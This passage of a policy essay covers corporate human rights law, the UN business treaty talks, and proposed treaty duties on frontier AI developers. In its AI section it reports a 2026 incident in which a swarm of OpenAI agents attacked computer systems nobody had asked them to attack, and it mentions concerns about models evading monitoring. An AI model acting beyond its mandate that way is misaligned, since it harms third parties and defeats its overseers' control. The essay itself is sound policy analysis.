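The new thresholds exclude about 70 percent of the companies that the directive would have covered. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counts 2,907 companies still in scope, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. The directive can therefore still reach a foreign company that sells enough in Europe, even if its home state does not want to regulate it.

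The change to the liability rules may matter more to victims than the thresholds. When someone is injured abroad, European courts usually apply the law of the country where the injury happened. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Survivors and relatives sued the factory's main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, but in 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed the case because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed. The 2024 directive would have made courts apply its liability rules even where foreign law otherwise governed the claim, and given victims at least five years to sue. The amendments removed this protection.

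Supporters of the cuts argued that the original rules would burden European companies and make them less competitive. Smaller businesses had a reasonable complaint, because large customers were likely to pass the paperwork down to them. That is a good reason to simplify procedures and raise thresholds, but not to make companies with more than 5,000 employees harder to sue.

### The Dutch case against Shell

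A court can also give the Principles legal effect without a due diligence law. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the Netherlands under a general rule of the civil code that requires people and companies to act with proper care towards others. The code does not specify what care an oil company owes to people threatened by climate change, so in May 2021 the District Court of The Hague used the Guiding Principles, among other sources, to decide. It reasoned that they express a widely accepted standard that applies to companies whether or not they have signed up to it. The court ordered Shell to cut the net emissions of its group, suppliers and customers by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, though for suppliers and customers it required only best efforts.

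An appeal court set the order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, and that human rights affect what Dutch law requires of a company. But it found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual oil company must cut its emissions. It also thought that if Shell stopped reselling other producers' fuel, competitors would sell it instead. Milieudefensie appealed, and the case was still before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026).

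Shell's duty came from the Dutch civil code. Judges used the Principles to interpret that duty, but neither court treated them as binding law. Soft law can therefore affect a company's legal duties without a new treaty or statute where national law already has a broad rule on negligence. The appeal also showed a limit of this method, because a general responsibility to respect human rights does not specify how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a company may emit.

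### Whether soft law delays binding law

Many human rights campaigners argue that voluntary standards shield companies from binding law. A company can publish a policy, improve its reputation and tell legislators that regulation is unnecessary. Governments can also cite voluntary standards to resist binding rules. When Ecuador proposed a binding treaty on companies, the United States objected that negotiations would undermine the Guiding Principles. Britain and the International Chamber of Commerce praised the Principles while insisting on the primacy of national law.

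Ruggie replied that earlier attempts at a comprehensive treaty had produced nothing for victims, and that a new one might take more than a decade. States first needed to agree on what companies should do, and the Principles gave them a common standard to build laws on. He did not accept that voluntary measures and national law were enough, and asked why, if they were, companies needed international arbitration against governments.

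The later laws mostly support Ruggie. The French, German and EU rules all use some version of the due diligence process he described, while the Norms led to no comparable legislation. The Rana Plaza collapse also put pressure on governments, but the Principles gave legislators a model that many large companies had already accepted. This makes it hard to argue that the Principles prevented binding law in Europe.

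The critics are more persuasive about liability. Agreement on a standard of conduct does not seem to produce agreement on who pays when a company falls short. Governments and companies agreed that due diligence was a good idea, but never that victims should be able to sue when a company failed to do it. Germany left out that right, and the EU removed its common version before anyone could use it.

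Ruggie also saw a role for binding law. In February 2011, before the Council's vote, he sent all UN member states a proposal for a binding instrument limited to gross abuses, such as genocide, extrajudicial killings, slavery and forced labour. He called such narrow agreements "precision tools" and thought they had a better chance than a treaty covering every human right.

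## The negotiations on a UN treaty on business and human rights

Governments did not take up Ruggie's proposal for a binding instrument limited to gross abuses. In September 2013 Ecuador, backed by the African and Arab groups, called for a treaty on companies and human rights in general. The Human Rights Council agreed in June 2014 to start negotiations. Twelve years later a working group of governments is still revising the text, which places nearly all its duties on states.

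### Resolution 26/9

Ecuador and South Africa sponsored the resolution that began the talks, and Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela supported it, according to *Historic Human Rights Council Resolution* by DAWN, a feminist network. The Human Rights Council adopted the resolution on 26 June 2014 by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 47 members voted in favour.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Elaboration of an international legally binding instrument on transnational corporations* (2014) records the vote. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and ten African states, including South Africa, were among those in favour. The United States, Japan and South Korea voted against, as did all nine EU members then on the Council, including Britain, France and Germany. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Saudi Arabia abstained. Ecuador had no vote because it was not on the Council that year. The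 next day the Council agreed without a vote to continue its work on the Guiding Principles. IHRB's *Latest Developments on Business and Human Rights* (2014) points out that the treaty resolution mentions these principles only once.

Under the resolution, the new working group was to write a binding treaty that would use international human rights law to "regulate" what transnational corporations and "other business enterprises" do. Supporters of direct obligations can read this as an instruction to bind companies directly. But the wording also fits a treaty that requires states to regulate companies, and the preamble supports that reading. It gives states the primary responsibility for human rights and companies only a "responsibility to respect" them, which is Ruggie's term.

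A footnote limited "other business enterprises" to those with transnational operations and excluded "local businesses registered in terms of relevant domestic law". A treaty with this scope would have covered the Western brands that bought clothes from Rana Plaza but not the Bangladeshi firms that ran the factories there. Read literally, the footnote might even exclude the subsidiary that poisoned the river, since a foreign group's subsidiary is normally registered in the host state. The drafters of the Norms had covered every business to avoid such gaps.

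### From duties on companies to duties on states

The open-ended intergovernmental working group (OEIGWG) spent its first two sessions, in 2015 and 2016, discussing what kind of treaty to write. Its Ecuadorian chair then published a list of possible contents, OEIGWG's *Elements for the Draft Legally Binding Instrument on Transnational Corporations* (2017), which set out separate obligations for states and companies. Companies "shall comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights", wherever they operated and throughout their supply chains. They would also have to prevent harm and "use their influence" to promote respect for rights, which revived the vague idea of influence that Ruggie had criticised in the Norms.

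Even this paper relied mostly on states for enforcement. States were to pass laws making companies liable and requiring each one to adopt a "vigilance plan", a term from the French law of that year. The paper also mentioned an international court for transnational corporations as something states might decide to create later.

The first complete text, the "zero draft" of July 2018, dropped direct obligations on companies. Its article on prevention required states to "ensure in their domestic legislation" that businesses carry out due diligence. According to CovAfrica's *A step along the road to a legally binding treaty on business* (2018), a law firm's commentary, the working group had earlier considered direct obligations, but the draft "would only impose obligations on state parties". The updated draft of 2023 keeps this structure, and its article on prevention requires states to "regulate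 effectively the activities of all business enterprises" under their authority.

LexBlog explains that corporate liability was controversial at the October 2017 session because legal systems treat it so differently and because states disagreed on whether companies can be liable for international crimes. The zero draft avoided that disagreement by making national law the source of liability. IISD's *Toward an International Convention on Business and Human Rights* (2018) called the focus on state obligations a reasonable choice.

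Dropping the company duties proposed in 2017 was reasonable, and victims probably lost less than campaigners feared, since the proposal included no court to enforce them. But it also removed the chance that a national judge or a later tribunal would apply those duties to a company whose state had failed to legislate.

The working group has also changed its position on which businesses to cover. *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (Uribe Terán, 2026) traces the changes draft by draft. The zero draft covered only transnational activities. In 2019 and 2020 the chair extended the text to all businesses, hoping to bring in the European Union and other rich states, which argued that a treaty on transnational companies alone would discriminate against them. The drafts since 2021 cover every business but emphasise transnational activities. The 2023 text would also let states impose lighter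 prevention duties on smaller firms.

Some governments want to restore a duty on companies. OEIGWG's *Updated draft legally binding instrument to regulate, in international human rights law* (2024) records states' proposed amendments to the 2023 text. One paragraph of the preamble refers to companies' "responsibility" to respect human rights. Cuba, Egypt, Bolivia, South Africa, Malawi and Colombia supported changing the word to "obligation", while Panama and Peru wanted to keep "responsibility". Britain wanted to add "as set out in the UN Guiding Principles", but Egypt opposed the addition.

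The choice of word has limited legal effect, because a preamble helps judges interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties. Companies would still have no obligations under the treaty unless the negotiators also rewrote the articles. But the amendment shows that several governments would accept, at least in principle, that companies have human rights obligations.

### How the treaty would work

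Suppose the state where the mine poisoned the river and the parent company's home state have both joined a treaty based on the current text. Each would first have to make businesses carry out due diligence. The home state's law would require the parent to look for risks at its subsidiary's mine and act on them. Due diligence should then have revealed the weak wall before anyone fell ill.

If the waste escaped anyway, national law would have to make the companies liable. As in the Anti-Bribery Convention, each state could choose between criminal, civil and administrative liability according to its own legal principles. It is harder to decide when a parent company should be liable for harm caused by its subsidiary. Under the 2021 draft's "failure to prevent" rule, a company would be liable if it controlled or supervised the business that caused the harm, or should have foreseen the risk, and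 did not take adequate steps to prevent it. This rule would probably cover a parent that refused to pay for a stronger wall. The 2023 text is more general. Uribe Terán lists Palestine, Mexico and campaign groups as the main supporters of strong liability rules and reports that business groups fear "unlimited liability".

Under the article on jurisdiction, the villagers could sue where the harm happened or where the company is domiciled, so the home state's courts would have to hear a claim against the parent. Negotiators are also discussing *forum necessitatis*, a rule that lets a court hear a case outside its normal jurisdiction when the claimants have nowhere else to sue. A firm duty to hear such cases would help claimants like the Tanzanians who sued Barrick Gold in Ontario, where a judge declined to hear their case.

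Successive drafts of the treaty would let victims ask the court to apply the law of the state where the company is domiciled. Under such a provision, the survivors of the Karachi factory fire could have asked the Dortmund court to apply German law to their claim against KiK, which failed because it missed the time limit under Pakistani law. Another article would require states to allow victims a reasonable time to sue.

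Proof is often the greatest difficulty for claimants, because the company holds the records of what it released and when. The 2021 draft would have required states to let judges reverse the burden of proof in appropriate cases, so that the company had to show it had not caused the pollution. The arbitrators in *Burlington* made a similar presumption against the oil company. Companies object that they could be held liable for harm they did not cause, but this risk is small if claimants must first show a plausible link. Uribe Terán describes the burden of proof as still under debate in 2025.

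The articles on victims and remedies would require states to remove obstacles such as high legal costs and to protect people who bring claims. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH, 2026) supports the chair's latest wording on this, including a clause protecting victims, their families and witnesses from intimidation and from interference with their privacy. This protection could matter more than any rule on jurisdiction to a villager who lives in the same district as the company's guards.

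Under the draft treaty, a committee of independent experts would read reports from governments and recommend improvements, as committees under other human rights treaties do. It could not summon a company or award damages. The working group's 2018 draft of an optional protocol would have let individuals complain to the committee, but the negotiations have concentrated on the main treaty. States could take disputes with one another to the International Court of Justice if both had agreed to this.

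The treaty would therefore bind states, and victims would rely on the resulting national laws in national courts. For the villagers, this could still be a large improvement on suing a parent company under its home state's existing law, but only if that state joins the treaty.

### What governments want

Ecuador's interest in the subject comes largely from the oil pollution that Texaco left in the Amazon and the long fight with Chevron that followed. But as chair, it has to find wording that enough states will accept, and some of its former allies think it has conceded too much. The Global Campaign, a network of more than 250 movements, unions and other groups, expressed "profound concerns" about the 2023 draft in *Rights for the People, Rules for TNCs!* (2023). In a later analysis, the Global Campaign (2024) complained that Articles 6 to 9, which cover prevention, remedy, liability and jurisdiction,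 repeated almost word for word suggestions that the chair had made informally alongside the negotiated text.

South Africa still wants a treaty focused on transnational corporations and supports calling their responsibility an obligation. This is consistent with its 2005 vote against Ruggie's appointment. Colombia takes similar positions and also wants human rights to prevail over conflicting trade and investment agreements. It has been among the most active supporters of a strong text in recent meetings.

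China and Russia both voted for the negotiations but have tried to limit the resulting treaty. China joined Egypt, Cuba and Iran in asking for more emphasis on sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to OEIGWG's *Updated draft legally binding instrument (version in track changes)* (2023). It also wanted the paragraph on companies' responsibility to cover only risks "directly linked" to a company's operations, products or services. Russia proposed deleting references to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, throughout the treaty. This deletion would matter most for companies that supply armies or work in war zones.

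The United States has opposed the process since 2014, though it took part in the 2023 negotiations and proposed amendments. One amendment would have replaced a reference to the UN Charter's provisions on cooperation with a reference to an article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. In February 2025 President Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council, which oversees the talks.

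The European Union's member states have still not given the European Commission a mandate to negotiate. In its *Opinion on the Updated Draft Business and Human Rights Treaty* (2023), France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) urged the French government to press for one. France and Portugal have worked as "friends of the chair", a group that looks for compromises between regions, but they do so only on their own behalf. In Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), two Austrian organisations called on their government to end its silence.

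Britain, no longer in the EU, has stayed close to its original position. In its October 2025 *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, the government thanked Ecuador for its leadership and reaffirmed its own commitment to the Guiding Principles.

The dispute over scope reflects economic interests as well as principle. A treaty limited to transnational corporations would spare domestic firms in the countries that support it, including many state-owned ones. A treaty covering all businesses would ensure that Western multinationals' local competitors face the same rules. The European argument for covering all businesses is better on the merits, because pollution from a mine is just as harmful when the owner is local. But the problems that justify an international treaty, such as limited liability within a group and courts that decline jurisdiction,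 mostly concern companies that operate across borders. It is sensible to address both points by covering every business and adding special rules for transnational groups, as negotiators have tried to do in recent drafts.

### Business federations and campaign groups

The main business federations rejected the direct obligations and much else in the 2017 elements paper. In ICC's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2017), they called the paper "a big step backwards" that endangered the consensus behind the Guiding Principles. They continued to object after the duties were moved from companies to states. According to ESCR-Net (2026), their representatives at the October 2025 session still wanted to delete or rewrite important provisions and preferred voluntary approaches.

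Business groups object especially to the rules on jurisdiction, which they say would undermine international law by giving courts power over cases with little connection to their countries. A speaker for ESCR-Net and the Syrian Legal Development Programme replied that Article 9 rests on "clear, accepted links". The place of harm and the company's domicile are plainly such links. The objection is stronger against *forum necessitatis*, which is designed for cases where the usual links are missing, though courts could limit the rule to people who have no other forum.

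Friends of the Earth Europe also objects to the presence of the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers at the negotiations. It quotes a campaigner who called this "an obscene conflict of interest" and accused business lobbies of threatening governments in the global South. A proposed clause on undue influence, Article 16.6, follows a provision in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention that protects health policy from the tobacco industry.

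The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. Cigarette makers profit from smoking, which the WHO tobacco convention is meant to reduce, while a treaty on human rights would regulate farms, banks and hospitals that can make money without abusing anyone. Negotiators also need to learn from businesses how supply chains work. Requiring lobbyists to disclose whom they represent and whom they have met would address the conflict of interest without losing that knowledge.

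The Global Campaign wants the treaty to place obligations directly on transnational corporations and to create an international tribunal that could judge them. It argues that states that profit from a company or fear it cannot be relied on to regulate it. The idea came up again at the October 2026 session, and Huruy (2026) reported in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* that it was gaining support in Geneva.

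A tribunal would fill the largest gap in the present text, since victims would no longer depend entirely on a national court. But it would face the difficulties that have held back the planned African criminal court, and it would rely on states to seize companies' assets. Governments that cannot agree on when a parent company is liable in their own courts are unlikely to let international judges decide that question soon. An optional protocol might be more realistic, because states that wanted a tribunal could create one without delaying the treaty.

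According to ESCR-Net, civil society groups at the 2025 session shared demands that included jurisdiction over harm abroad, joint liability across supply chains and protection from corporate influence. None of these demands requires international law to bind companies directly.

### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The eleventh session met in Geneva from 20 to 24 October 2025 under the Ecuadorian diplomat Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez. CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations, reports in its assessment, *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), that 63 states took part. The states went through Articles 12 to 24, which deal with cooperation between courts and governments, the treaty's relationship to other agreements, the committee of experts and formal matters such as ratification.

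The chair also presented 13 new formulations for Articles 4 to 11, the part of the treaty that matters most to victims. He had circulated them less than a week before the session, and governments made only general comments and asked for more time. Some Gulf states opposed language on gender and sexual diversity. Supporters of a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment tried to put it back into the text, but ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, reported that they failed.

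The working group adopted the session's report and recommendations by consensus, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 5* (2025) records. The chair said he intended to finish the treaty within two years. Uribe Terán, who supports the treaty, called the session a "qualitative leap" and thought most of the technical preparation was complete. That seems optimistic, because delegates had finished going through the articles but had not agreed on scope, liability or jurisdiction. They had agreed to continue negotiating, which does not commit any state to the resulting treaty.

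Three informal consultations followed in 2026, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *12th session of the UN Intergovernmental Working Group* lists their subjects. Delegates returned to Articles 12 to 24 on 7 and 8 April and discussed the definitions, purpose and scope over the next two days. On 28 and 29 May they discussed the preamble, the definitions again, and how to proceed.

Thirty-five states attended in May, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. A campaigner from FIAN International, which works on the right to food, told ESCR-Net (2026) that governments had analysed gaps in the law well, but that Saudi Arabia, Japan, Britain and Russia had been defensive. Colombia, Mexico and Palestine argued for stronger protections, and Brazil and Uruguay later joined them. FIDH complained that the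 draft preamble gave too much weight to the good that businesses do and too little to the harm that had led to the negotiations.

These alignments differ from the 2014 vote. Russia voted for the negotiations but now resists parts of the text, while Brazil and Mexico abstained but now want a stronger treaty. The early division between rich and poor countries therefore does not reliably predict which states would ratify.

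The twelfth session took place from 12 to 16 October 2026 (United Nations, *12th IGWG session on TNCs and OBEs*, 2026), a week earlier than the working group had first planned. Its main tasks were to settle a programme for 2027 and confirm that the chair would write a new draft, according to CIDSE's *UN Legally Binding Instrument* (2026). The chair had told delegates in May that he planned to publish the revised draft in 2027. Campaigners asked him to keep the strongest protections and any proposals with broad support from states, and to put quality before speed.

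It will be hard to meet both that request and the chair's two-year target, which expires in October 2027. Governments need time to study a new draft, and those that dislike it will want to reopen the same arguments. After the working group finishes, the text must go to the Human Rights Council and then normally to the General Assembly before states can sign it, and ratification may take years more.

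### A treaty without the main home states

Unless their positions change, the United States, Japan and Britain will stay out of the treaty, and the European Union may too. The treaty would then not require their courts to hear the villagers' claim or their legislatures to regulate the parent company. The villagers could rely only on the national law that the Zambians used against Vedanta.

The Anti-Bribery Convention shows why home states matter. It led to hundreds of sanctions because most of the big exporting countries joined and their prosecutors brought cases. These countries had a commercial reason to join, since each wanted its rivals' companies to stop paying bribes. No comparable group of exporting countries is pushing for the human rights treaty. European governments might have formed one, because companies that must carry out due diligence at home would benefit if American and Chinese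 competitors had to do the same. Instead, they responded to complaints about competitiveness by cutting back their own due diligence rules.

Uribe Terán argues that these cuts make the treaty more necessary, because a government can weaken a national law during an economic downturn but would find a universal standard harder to abandon. He is right that treaties are harder to undo, but governments have to ratify them first. If the treaty had strong rules on liability and applicable law, EU members that ratified it would have to accept much of what they removed from their directive in 2026.

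A treaty joined mainly by host states would still have some effects. Many host states are also home states, so a Brazilian or South African mining company working in another member state would face claims in its home country's courts. Members could also agree to enforce one another's judgments, as proposed in earlier drafts. An American oil company that lost a case in one member state could lose property in another, even though the United States had stayed out. Enforcing courts would need to be able to refuse judgments obtained by fraud, or disputes like *Chevron* could arise in several countries at once.

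The treaty would do less to protect members from claims by foreign investors. The draft would have states interpret their investment agreements consistently with their human rights obligations. But if Ecuador has an agreement with a state outside the treaty, arbitrators have little reason to interpret it in light of a treaty that only Ecuador has accepted. A government that tightened its mining rules to comply with the treaty could still face a claim for compensation.

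Host states may also worry that investors will move to countries that have not joined. This danger would shrink if states competing for the same investment ratified together, much like the agreement among developing countries that Vázquez suggested as a defence against a race to the bottom. Joint ratification would work better for copper than for clothing, because copper companies can't easily avoid a treaty that covers most of the world's copper, while clothing companies can move their orders to another country within a season.

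China, the home state of many of the world's biggest companies, could make the largest difference by joining the treaty. People harmed by Chinese mines and dams abroad might gain a right to sue in China, and Western governments would find it harder to argue that the treaty would put only their own companies at a disadvantage. But China has defended sovereignty and argued for narrowing companies' responsibility throughout the negotiations, and its 2014 vote to start them is weak evidence that it would open its courts to foreign claimants.

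## Direct duties for frontier AI developers

The treaty on business and human rights would apply to AI companies as it would to mining companies, through the laws of the states that joined it. The first treaty written specifically for AI also works through national laws, and so do draft treaties by campaigners who want to stop the most dangerous AI development.

### What binds AI developers today

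The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the Strasbourg human rights court, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration later.

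This choice was a compromise. Some governments wanted the same rules for companies and public bodies, while others, including the United States, wanted to leave companies out. A government that takes the second option does not have to legislate, and could argue that voluntary commitments are an appropriate measure. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so much of the work of training a new model would fall outside it. The United States signed in September 2024, but signing does not oblige it to carry out the convention, and China took no part in the negotiations.

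The UN's guidance on AI is soft law. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, and in 2023 it published a list of the human rights risks of generative AI. In June 2025, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights published a report that focuses on governments and businesses that buy and deploy AI. Under this guidance, a developer should carry out due diligence on its models and respond when customers misuse them.

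The developers have also made their own promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models are to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee overseeing all three. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It identifies the companies more precisely than any treaty does, but gives nobody the power to enforce it.

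### Whom the draft AI treaties bind

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The American institute expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took to train.

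*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a similar text, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Article IV, each party promises not to conduct such training runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. An international agency could demand a developer's training code, refuse permission for a run, or order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. States outside the treaty could not have such chips at all.

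Both proposals bind companies indirectly. In the website's draft, the agency can order a company to pause, but Article IV does not itself oblige the company to obey, so the state has to enforce the order. The choice is telling because these drafters believe everyone's life is at stake and had no reason to prefer a weak tool. They focused on chips and buildings, which governments can find and seize, rather than on the legal status of the companies using them.

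### Complicity and dangerous development

A developer might supply a model to a security service that uses it to pick out dissidents for torture, or to an army that uses it to choose targets while deliberately attacking civilians. These cases fit the existing law of complicity, since the company has helped with a main crime. The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* made a similar allegation about a surveillance system. American courts will no longer hear such a claim under the Alien Tort Statute, but a prosecutor elsewhere might bring charges under a knowledge test.

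AI changes the evidence more than the law. Van Anraat had no control over his chemicals once he had delivered them, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can often see how a customer is using it and cut the customer off. Continuing the service after learning of the attacks would be strong evidence against the company. But the developer may be unable to see how a model is used on an army's own classified network. Knowledge may also be divided between a safety team that has seen suspicious requests and a sales team that knows who the customer is. The senior-officer test would then work as badly as it did for the haulage company.

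Dangerous development is a different problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes an incident that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

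No established international crime covers a company that carelessly trains a frontier AI system. A company cannot be an accomplice when no main crime has happened, and an attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime. Even if people later died, carelessness would not amount to a crime against humanity, which requires an attack directed against civilians.

States can write international rules that deal with a danger before anyone is hurt. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to ban people and companies from making or stockpiling chemical weapons, whether or not anyone uses them. Its inspectors also visit private chemical plants. An AI treaty could do something similar.

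### One clause, drafted three ways

The clause is simple to state. Nobody may train an AI model above an agreed limit without an outside safety evaluation. As a duty on states, it might run:

> Each State Party shall prohibit any company under its jurisdiction from training an AI model above the agreed limit until an approved outside evaluator has certified the company's safety measures. The State Party shall stop any training run that breaches this rule.

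As a duty on companies:

> No company shall train an AI model above the agreed limit until an approved outside evaluator has certified its safety measures. This duty applies whether or not national law provides for it.

The combined version would keep the second text and add a paragraph for states:

> Each State Party shall enforce this duty against companies and data centres under its jurisdiction, admit the treaty's inspectors, and carry out their orders to pause a training run.

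| | Duty on states | Duty on companies | Duty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Each state that joins | Each state that joins; companies have no vote | Each state that joins; companies have no vote |
| Who inspects | A national regulator | International inspectors, if the state lets them in | International inspectors, whom the state must admit |
| Who punishes | National authorities | An international body, if the treaty creates one | National authorities, with an international body in reserve if the treaty creates one |
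| Who can stop a run | The state where the computers are | Nobody, without that state's help | The state where the computers are, on the inspectors' order |
| If the company moves to a state outside the treaty | It usually escapes | It stays bound only while it keeps a link to a member | The same, but members must act against whatever it leaves behind |
| If the home state objects | It stays out, or joins and breaks its promise | The company is in breach, but may be safe at home | Other members can act against both |

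States could agree by treaty that the duty binds "every company", but they have no general power to legislate for an American company training a model in Texas if the United States has not joined. The treaty would need a link to the company, such as incorporation, managers, computers or customers in a member state. Members could then fine the company's local subsidiary or seize its property, but they could not switch off the computers in Texas.

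Moving is also harder for an AI developer than for a clothing company. The developer can reincorporate abroad with some paperwork, but it needs chips, electricity and buildings that take years to assemble. It could rent computers in another country, so the clause should cover whoever operates the data centre as well as whoever trains the model. Otherwise a developer could use a new subsidiary with no assets for each training run, much as a mining group can leave a bankrupt subsidiary liable for a poisoned river.

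Even a home state that has joined may object to a particular inspection. The American statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Governments would want the same exception for AI and would probably use it more, because armies and intelligence agencies depend on the same models. Under the combined version, the company's duty would not depend on the state's cooperation, so the company still could not lawfully start the run without the certificate if the state refused an inspection.

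An evaluator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the first certificate would have to rest on the developer's previous model, security and monitoring plans. The evaluator would then need to test the new model at intervals during the training run, with power to recommend a pause. Amodei's essay proposes a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has committed itself to this, and Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with such evaluators. But Anthropic invited these evaluators itself, and the treaty would have to prevent companies from choosing lenient evaluators or dismissing strict ones.

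### Setting the limit

Each version needs a limit that an inspector can measure. The draft treaties base theirs on computation, which inspectors can estimate before a run begins from the number of chips and the length of the run. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computation. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models.

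In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, or pretraining loss, as another measure. It scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

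Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
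- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions.

He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are convincing objections to using loss as the only limit. The treaty clause would probably work best with a fairly low computation threshold to decide when inspectors must come in, and a set of capability tests to decide whether the run may continue.

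Such limits would need frequent revision, which is awkward if breaking them is an offence. The website's draft treaty would let the agency's director-general change the computation limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A state can reasonably accept this as a condition of membership, but a company facing punishment could object, as Judge Lettieri did in Lebanon's contempt cases, that the law must define an offence in advance. To meet this objection, the treaty could require companies to stop any run that exceeds a new limit at once, but penalise them only if they continue after being notified.

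### The case for direct duties

Unlike the Norms of 2003, which covered every business, a treaty on frontier AI could place one duty on perhaps a dozen well-known companies. Ruggie's main objection to the Norms would not apply, because the treaty would not have to divide responsibility for health or housing between companies and governments. The duty is also a prohibition, the kind of duty that companies can take on most easily.

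Supporters can also point to the weakness of national regulators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that sees AI as a race with a rival state has a reason to be lenient with its own developers. It may also depend on them for military systems and economic growth.

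Another argument, which comes from the companies themselves, is that one standard everywhere would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, its proposal is closer to the White House accord than to the treaty clause.

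Knox's test for any direct duty is whether an indirect one would be enough. For AI, an indirect duty on the home state will usually be enough if that state is willing to enforce the limit. A direct duty will do little better if the home state refuses to join the treaty, because that state still controls the computers. Direct duties would help most where the home state has joined but enforces the limit weakly. A court there might apply the duty without waiting for the regulator, and other treaty members could act against the company's business on their own territory.

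To get that benefit, the treaty would have to let somebody invoke the duty before there were any victims. It could give the right to seek a court order to the inspectors, other member states, and employees who learn of a secret run, as France's vigilance law does for unions and campaigners.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that any version needs the consent of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China's premier had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation two months earlier, but a forum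 for governments would require much less of China than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The two governments have since taken a smaller step, a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it in his second essay, where he also favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Those aims are hard to combine fully, because the chips are one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for accepting inspection.

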